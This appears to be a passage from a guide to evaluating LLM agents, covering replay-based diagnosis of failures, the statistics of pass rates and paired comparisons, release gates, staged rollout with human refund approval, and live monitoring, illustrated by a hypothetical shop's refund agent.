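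The changed refund made things worse, which a reader of the log might not have predicted. But five attempts per action are too few to settle a single case. If two actions were equally good, a gap as large as 4 out of 5 against 1 out of 5 would still occur about 21% of the time. A gap of 16 out of 20 against 4 out of 20 gives the same score but would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

### What ReplayRCA found

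The benchmark contains 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps each. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and rarely succeeded when restarted, so the results apply only to repeatable failures.

Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from +40 to +63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is not a good reason to choose one model over another. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, at which Haiku scored +47.4.

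Always choosing the last step did not work well here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to correct the last one. Agreement with other models was also a poor predictor of success. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, but ranked eighth for causal repair.

No model repaired five of the failures. Some of these may contain several independent mistakes, which a single action cannot fix.

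The researchers also had some of the models supervise the same runs live. Each supervisor could replace one irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol's repair score on the 62 failing runs fell from +45.2 to +30.6 in this role. Three other models showed no significant difference between the two roles. So a model that explains failures well may not make a good guardrail, and a team should test it separately for that use.

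### Repairable steps and shared blame

Repairing a step can save a run even if the run first went wrong earlier. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that fails to read the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step could save the run. To find the decisive step, a team has to test the earlier candidates too.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, looks for the last point at which the agent could still have avoided the failure. The method restores the run before a step and lets the same model choose again, without suggesting a better action. Suppose the shop does this 20 times at each model call of the original refund run, but with the lamp delivered 60 days ago:

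| Model call where the agent chooses again | Original request | Runs that still pay the refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_order` | 10 of 20 |
| 2 | `issue_refund` | 10 of 20 |
| 3 | `send_email` | 20 of 20 |
| 4 | Final reply | 20 of 20 |

Shah's rule is to choose the latest step where trying again makes a clear difference, which here is call 2. Call 1 seems to matter as much, but only because restarting there also reruns call 2. The later `issue_refund` span only carries out the model's earlier output.

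Two steps can also share the blame. Suppose the agent misreads the delivery date and skips the policy check, and correcting either mistake would have prevented the refund. Each mistake then seems fully responsible. Shah divides the blame with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's effect over all combinations of the other steps. In this example, each mistake would get half. In an artificial case with two equally responsible steps, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45. Shah tested it only on small artificial models with known answers, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

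### What a faithful replay requires

A replay is informative only if the restored run matches the original at the point of the change. This requires copying the environment, including anything not in the database. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, showed that this is difficult, using a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states, restored them and continued from each with a fixed script instead of a model.

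The restored copies had the same contents as the originals, but runs continued from them differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies did not include the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, so different tool calls failed. Saving and restoring that position removed every difference.

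Five copies of each state all matched, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. Detecting it requires comparing a restored run with the original. In this test the final results stayed the same in every case, but a model that read different error messages might have acted differently.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, published in November, studied 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for shopping, music, payments and similar tasks. They ran the agents' recorded code again without changes. They did this once with the original settings as far as they could reconstruct them, and once with the random-number generator reset before every step:

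| What had to match the original run | Matches with reconstructed settings | Matches with random numbers reset |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test result | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test result | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test result only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The gap shrinks from 26 runs in the first row to four in the second. Most of the mismatches came from login tokens with different expiry times, which changed the printed text but not the checked result. In the other four runs, the stored data differed.

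Replays that matched on every check could still behave differently afterwards. In one case, two replays had the same output, database and test result. Liu and Lu then requested the same password reset in both, and the databases differed afterwards because the random-number generators were in different positions. When they ran a short program that logged out and then reused an earlier login token, one replay accepted the token and the other rejected it.

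A different reset code is usually harmless, but a rejected login could change whether a correction works. The study used one old version of AppWorld and did not measure how often such differences lead to a wrong diagnosis. Before testing a correction, the shop could sensibly replay the recorded calls unchanged and compare each tool's result with the trace.

Some environments cannot be restored reliably even with this care. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, rebuilt earlier states by repeating the recorded actions. Small differences in interface timing sometimes made the replay diverge from the original run, so the researchers retried up to three times and excluded runs where the replay failed.

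The model's randomness can make continuations differ even in a perfectly restored environment, so a team should compare success rates over several of them.

The complete ReplayRCA study, including pilots, used 66,074 model calls, with 822 million input tokens and 141 million output tokens, which would cost about $3,050 at the shop's invented prices. Replaying the shop's own short runs is much cheaper. At $0.0326 per run, 20 continuations with a correction and 20 with the original action cost at most $1.30.

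### When the environment cannot be restored

A team can still test a single decision without restoring anything or running any tools, because a model call depends only on its input. The shop can send the model the recorded instructions, tool definitions and messages from just before the refund 20 times, and count how often it requests `check_policy`. Repeating the test with a clearer instruction shows whether the new wording changes that decision, but not whether the rest of the run would succeed.

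A team can test more than one step by supplying recorded tool results. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a system that records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. During a replay, developers choose which parts run live, and the system returns recorded outputs for the others. The replay is faithful as long as each output depends only on its recorded input. A tool that reads a clock or a database can break that condition. The record also has no result for a call that the original agent never made. If the corrected agent requests `check_policy`, the shop has to run that tool live or write a result by hand.

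The shop can also rebuild the failure as a new test case. It can create an order with the same dates and amounts in a test database, run the agent from the start, and see whether the agent fails in the same way. If it does, the shop can restore the test case and rerun it as often as it likes. If it doesn't, the shop may have left out something that contributed to the original failure.

Failing that, the shop can have a model suggest the decisive step in each failed run, then count how often it picks each kind of step. If 30 of 50 suggestions point to the model call just before a refund, the developers should look there first, even though many of the suggestions may be wrong. They can then change the prompt or the tool and compare the failure rates of the old and new versions over many fresh runs. A clear fall in the failure rate would show that the change helps, even if nobody learns which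 step caused each failure.

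## From scores to a release decision

Suppose a new version of the shop's agent passes 45 of 50 test tasks. Before releasing it, the shop needs to know how precise that score is and how the current version does on the same tasks. It also has to read the five failures, because one wrong refund may matter more than four badly worded emails.

### How precise a score is

A pass rate of 90% on 50 tasks is an estimate, and another 50 tasks of the same kind would give a somewhat different one. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty. If *p* is the observed pass rate, *n* the number of tasks and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

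[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 45 passes in 50 tasks, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. With ten times as many tasks and the same pass rate (450 passes in 500 tasks), it narrows only to about a third of that width, from 87% to 92%.

The interval accounts only for random variation. It assumes that the tasks are a random sample of what customers will ask, but tasks written by developers or a model are not such a sample.

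Measuring rare failures takes many more runs. If the agent makes no wrong refunds in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes nearly 370 runs with no wrong refunds.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Suppose the current version passes 80 of 100 tasks and the new one passes 88. If each version had its own 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −2 to +18 percentage points, so the new version might be slightly worse. If both versions run the same 100 tasks, the shop can compare them task by task:

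| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Current version passes | 79 | 1 |
| Current version fails | 9 | 11 |

On 90 tasks the two versions had the same result, which says nothing about which is better. On the other ten, the new version won nine times. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. (This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test.) Let *b* be the tasks that only the new version passes and *c* those that only the current one passes. The difference and its standard error are

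*d* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Here *d* is 8 points and the interval, *d* ± 1.96 SE, runs from +2 to +14.

Pairing removes the variation that comes from some tasks being hard for both versions. It doesn't help if the two versions' failures are unrelated. If the new version had passed 18 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 10 that the old one passed, the totals could still be 88 and 80, but the interval would again run from −2 to +18.

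A version can also fail a task by chance, so the shop should run every task several times. It can then subtract the current version's pass rate from the new version's on each task, and calculate the confidence interval from the spread of those differences. Repeated runs cannot replace new tasks, however. If an agent always passes half of 20 tasks and always fails the rest, running each task five times gives 100 results, but the margin of error on the pass rate is still about 22 points either way because there are only 20 tasks. Treating the 100 results as independent would wrongly reduce that margin to about 10 points.

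### The chance of succeeding every time

A shop wants its agent to handle a request correctly for every customer who makes it. Pass^k is the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, then pass^k = *p*ᵏ. Under that assumption, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time succeeds on all of eight attempts only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

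Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that serve customers. It says pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, suits tools where one good answer is enough. Pass@k would be misleading for refunds, because the agent may already have paid someone during a failed attempt.

An agent's pass^k depends on how its failures are spread across tasks, as well as on its average pass rate. Suppose an agent passes 80% of the tasks every time and has a 50% chance of passing each of the others. Its average pass rate is 90%, and its pass^8 is about 80% because it never fails most of the tasks. Differences in difficulty also explain how the programming agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues could average 34.4% and still solve 15.5% of problems five times out of five. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved about 0.5% of them all five times.

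A team should therefore calculate pass^k for each task and average the results. If *c* of *n* runs of a task succeed, the estimate is the share of all groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With four successes in five runs and *k* = 2, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.6. Low values on a few tasks show developers which requests the agent handles unreliably.

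### Building a release gate

A release gate is a set of conditions that a version must meet before it reaches users. Huo and colleagues advise writing these conditions in advance, and stating them in terms of results over many runs. The shop's gate might look like this:

| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Hard rules | In no run does the agent refund an order without a completed policy check, refund one outside the 30 days, or refund one twice |
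| Repaired failures | At least 95% of runs on previously repaired failures pass |
| Judged scores | On each criterion in the rubric, the new version is less than 5 percentage points worse than the current one |
| Cost and latency | The average run costs at most $0.05, and 95% of replies arrive within 10 seconds |
| Human review | Someone who knows the policy reads 30 randomly chosen runs that passed everything else and finds no serious fault |

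The team doesn't need to compare hard-rule violations with the current version's, because a refund outside the policy is wrong even if the current version pays it too. But a requirement of zero violations becomes stricter as the team adds runs. An agent that breaks a rule in 0.5% of runs has a 39% chance of being caught in 100 runs and a 92% chance in 500, so the shop should keep the number of runs fixed.

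For judged scores, the gate should pass a new version only if the whole interval for the difference from the old version lies above −5 points. Otherwise, the team should test more tasks. "No significant difference" is a poor standard because a small test rarely finds one. Suppose the new version gains six tasks out of 100 and loses eight. The difference is −2 points, with an interval from −9 to +5. This doesn't show that the new version is worse, but it could be 9 points worse.

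The human reviewer looks for faults that no rule or judge covers. If 10% of the passing runs contain such a fault, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 2% do, the chance falls to 45%.

Practitioners disagree about how to combine the scores. Anthropic accepts weighted averages and recommends partial credit, since an agent that identifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. *AI Evals* discourages complicated weighted scores and prefers the share of cases that pass every check, with one figure for faults that should block a release and another for faults the team can tolerate. Both sources have a commercial interest (Anthropic sells models, and the guide's authors sell a course), and neither cites a controlled comparison. Partial credit helps a team see whether the agent is improving during development, but the separate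 figures are safer for a release decision.

### Reading runs before accepting the result

A surprising score often comes from the test itself. Arize, which sells evaluation software, gives an example in *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*. An Anthropic engineer named Buleandra found a large improvement in a newer model. The transcripts showed that the model had begun to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the test program. Once Buleandra repaired the program, much of the improvement disappeared.

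Errors in a test can also give a good agent a low score. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The scoring code had rejected "96.12" because the correct answer was listed as "96.124991…", and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed these faults and ran the model in a less restrictive agent program. Because the program also changed, the scoring errors don't account for the whole gain.

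### How a gate goes wrong

**The team tunes the agent or the threshold to the test set.** Suppose developers try 20 prompts, each with a true pass rate of 80%, on 50 tasks. If the results vary independently, the best prompt will score about 90% by luck alone. Repairing one failing case after another, or lowering a threshold because the new version just missed it, has the same effect more slowly. Running the chosen prompt on cases not used to choose it would give an estimate that is right on average.

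**The judge or the test set changes.** Either change makes old scores hard to compare with new ones, so the shop has to score both versions of the agent with the same judge and the same test cases.

**An average can hide serious failures.** Suppose the current version passes 170 of 200 tasks (85%) and the new one passes 180 (90%). The new version answers more questions about postage correctly, but it pays four refunds on lamps delivered 60 days ago, which the current version never does. A hard rule against such refunds would block the release despite the higher average.

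The coffee company's gate passed conversations even when its judge had written notes about bugs in them, because nothing connected the notes to the pass decision.

A team can test its gate by giving it a version that should fail. The shop could create one version without the instruction to check the policy and another with the refund limit in the prompt raised from 30 days to 90, then confirm that the gate blocks both.

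### Keeping the test set useful

A test set loses value as developers repair the failures in it and customers start asking for other things. *AI Evals* describes a routine for renewing it:

1. A person who knows the product reads at least 30 varied traces and writes a free-form note on the first thing that went wrong in each.
2. The reader groups similar notes into kinds of failure and counts them. A model can help with the grouping.
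3. A model suggests further examples from the remaining traces, and the reader accepts or rejects each one. This continues until new traces stop revealing new kinds of failure, usually after 100 or so.
4. The team fixes the obvious faults and turns the important failures into test cases.

The guide recommends reviewing at least 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 in each week between. Every batch should include some random traces, because a search for known failures won't find unknown ones. These numbers come from the authors' experience with clients, and a small shop could reasonably review fewer.

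Anthropic separates capability tests from regression tests. A capability test contains tasks the agent still struggles with, so it should start with a low pass rate. A regression test contains tasks the agent already handles, and its pass rate should stay near 100%. When the agent masters a capability task, the task moves to the regression test.

*AI Evals* would go further and run a test less often, or retire it, once everything passes, though the choice should depend on cost and risk. A database check that costs almost nothing can run forever, while an expensive judge of email style can be retired once it stops finding faults. The guide would run even an expensive judge before every release if it guards against a severe failure, such as disclosing confidential information.

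A test that everything passes can also hide improvements. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests were single-step problems and the model's gains were on longer tasks.

The two guides give different advice about when to write tests. Anthropic recommends writing tests for planned abilities before the agent has them. *AI Evals* generally advises against this, because developers are bad at predicting how a model will fail, but makes an exception for constraints with a clear definition of success. The 30-day limit is such a constraint, so the shop can write that test on the first day. It would do better to read some conversations before writing tests for confusing explanations.

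The team should also hold back part of the set, for example 50 of 150 cases, and run it only for release decisions. Closely related cases should go on the same side of the split. If developers have worked on the nine-day lamp case, a held-out case with a ten-day lamp tests almost nothing new. Once someone reads a held-out failure to fix it, that case should move to the working set and a new one should replace it.

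### What teams do

Most evidence about practice comes from surveys. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and analysed survey answers about 86 agents in live or pilot use for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected results and relied on user feedback, live monitoring and experiments with real users.

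In the survey, 74% of respondents reported using human review, 52% LLM judges and 42% rules. Only 31 people answered that question, so the 95% interval for human review runs from about 57% to 86%. Respondents could choose several methods, so the figure doesn't support the abstract's statement that 74% "depend primarily" on people. In the interviews, every team with an LLM judge also used human review. Some teams had the judge rate its confidence in each response, sent the low-confidence ones to experts, and checked a random sample of the rest.

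Testing does not prevent all customer-facing failures. In June 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 157 people at companies with at least 100 employees. The results, in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap*, were:

| In the past 12 months | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| An agent or other LLM feature passed internal tests and then failed customers | 50% |
| No such failure | 36% |
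| The company runs no tests before release | 8% |
| The company doesn't track causes well enough to know | 6% |

Half of the respondents reported a failure, and half of those had seen it happen more than once. Leaving out the companies that run no tests raises the share reporting a failure from 50% to about 54%. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a comparable figure of 61% from VentureBeat's August survey of 140 respondents. The increase is small enough to be chance, and the respondents to both surveys volunteered.

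These figures do not show how often a release gate is wrong. A company that released 50 good versions and one bad one counts the same as a company whose only release failed. The survey also didn't count the bad versions that testing stopped. Applause's *The State of Digital Quality in Testing AI 2026* (2026) reports that some of the company's customers held back agents that tests showed were not ready, but it doesn't say how many, and Applause sells testing.

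Many companies still want automated tests alone to make the release decision. In August, 56% of respondents whose companies use autonomous agents said they let automated tests approve some changes to live systems without human review, or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. Plumb notes that more of the August respondents made final purchasing decisions, but support for automated approval also fell within that group.

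A new model is a good reason to rerun the whole gate, even if nothing else in the agent has changed. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's October survey, in which 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live system within the past year. Of those, 45% said performance fell and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the old model. The work took at least a few weeks for 70%. Anthropic says teams with good tests can upgrade in days, but we can't confirm this from Marshall's figures because they don't separate companies with such tests from those without.

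### Staged rollout and live monitoring

In a staged rollout, a team gives the new version to a small share of users and increases the share only if nothing goes wrong. For the shop it could go like this:

1. The new version receives copies of live requests, but it cannot pay refunds or send emails. The shop compares its intended actions with those of the current version.
2. A random 5% of customers get the new version, and an employee approves every refund before payment.
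3. The share rises to 25% and then to 100%, and the need for approval ends for small refunds.
4. If the agent breaks a hard rule at any stage, the software returns all customers to the old version.

The copied requests are safe but only partly realistic, because once the new version replies differently from the current one, the customer's next message no longer fits the conversation.

A staged rollout can find failures that are too rare for a test set. If a fault occurs in one conversation out of 1,000, a gate with 500 runs will miss it 61% of the time. A shop with 20,000 conversations a week would expect one such fault per week while the agent handles 5% of traffic, compared with 20 after a full release.

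Live use also exposes conditions that the shop did not simulate. Customers ask about things missing from the test set, send photographs, or leave when the agent asks too many questions. The payment service may slow down on a busy day, and the provider may change which model a general name refers to. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% of companies surveyed by Sinch, which sells customer-communication services, had withdrawn an agent. The withdrawals could reflect weak testing before release, good monitoring afterwards, or both.

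Small differences take longer to detect. If 5% of customers complain about the current version and 6% about the new one, the shop needs roughly 8,000 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Assigning customers to a version at random also matters, because if the shop compared this week's complaints with last week's, a sale or a postal strike could cause the difference.

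Live monitoring has to examine what the agent did as well as whether the service is running. In VentureBeat's June survey, 51% of respondents monitored only whether the agent was functioning, and 23% automatically checked whether its output was correct. In a survey of IT professionals reported in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026), 56% could not measure the quality of their agents' output. A wrong refund produces no error message, and the customer who receives it is unlikely to complain, so neither a response-time dashboard nor a feedback button would reveal it.

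The shop can run its path rules on every live trace and use an LLM judge on a nightly sample. Huo and colleagues also suggest setting up automatic alerts for repeated failures and unusual sequences of tool calls, letting users report problems, and linking each report to its trace.

Returning to the old version stops new mistakes but doesn't undo the ones already made. The shop has to find every wrong payment in the traces and decide whether to ask for the money back. Huo and colleagues therefore advise deciding before release which actions need approval in advance, which need only a later review, and which the agent may take alone. For example, the shop could require approval for any refund above $100, review the agent's emails after they are sent, and let the agent look up orders freely.
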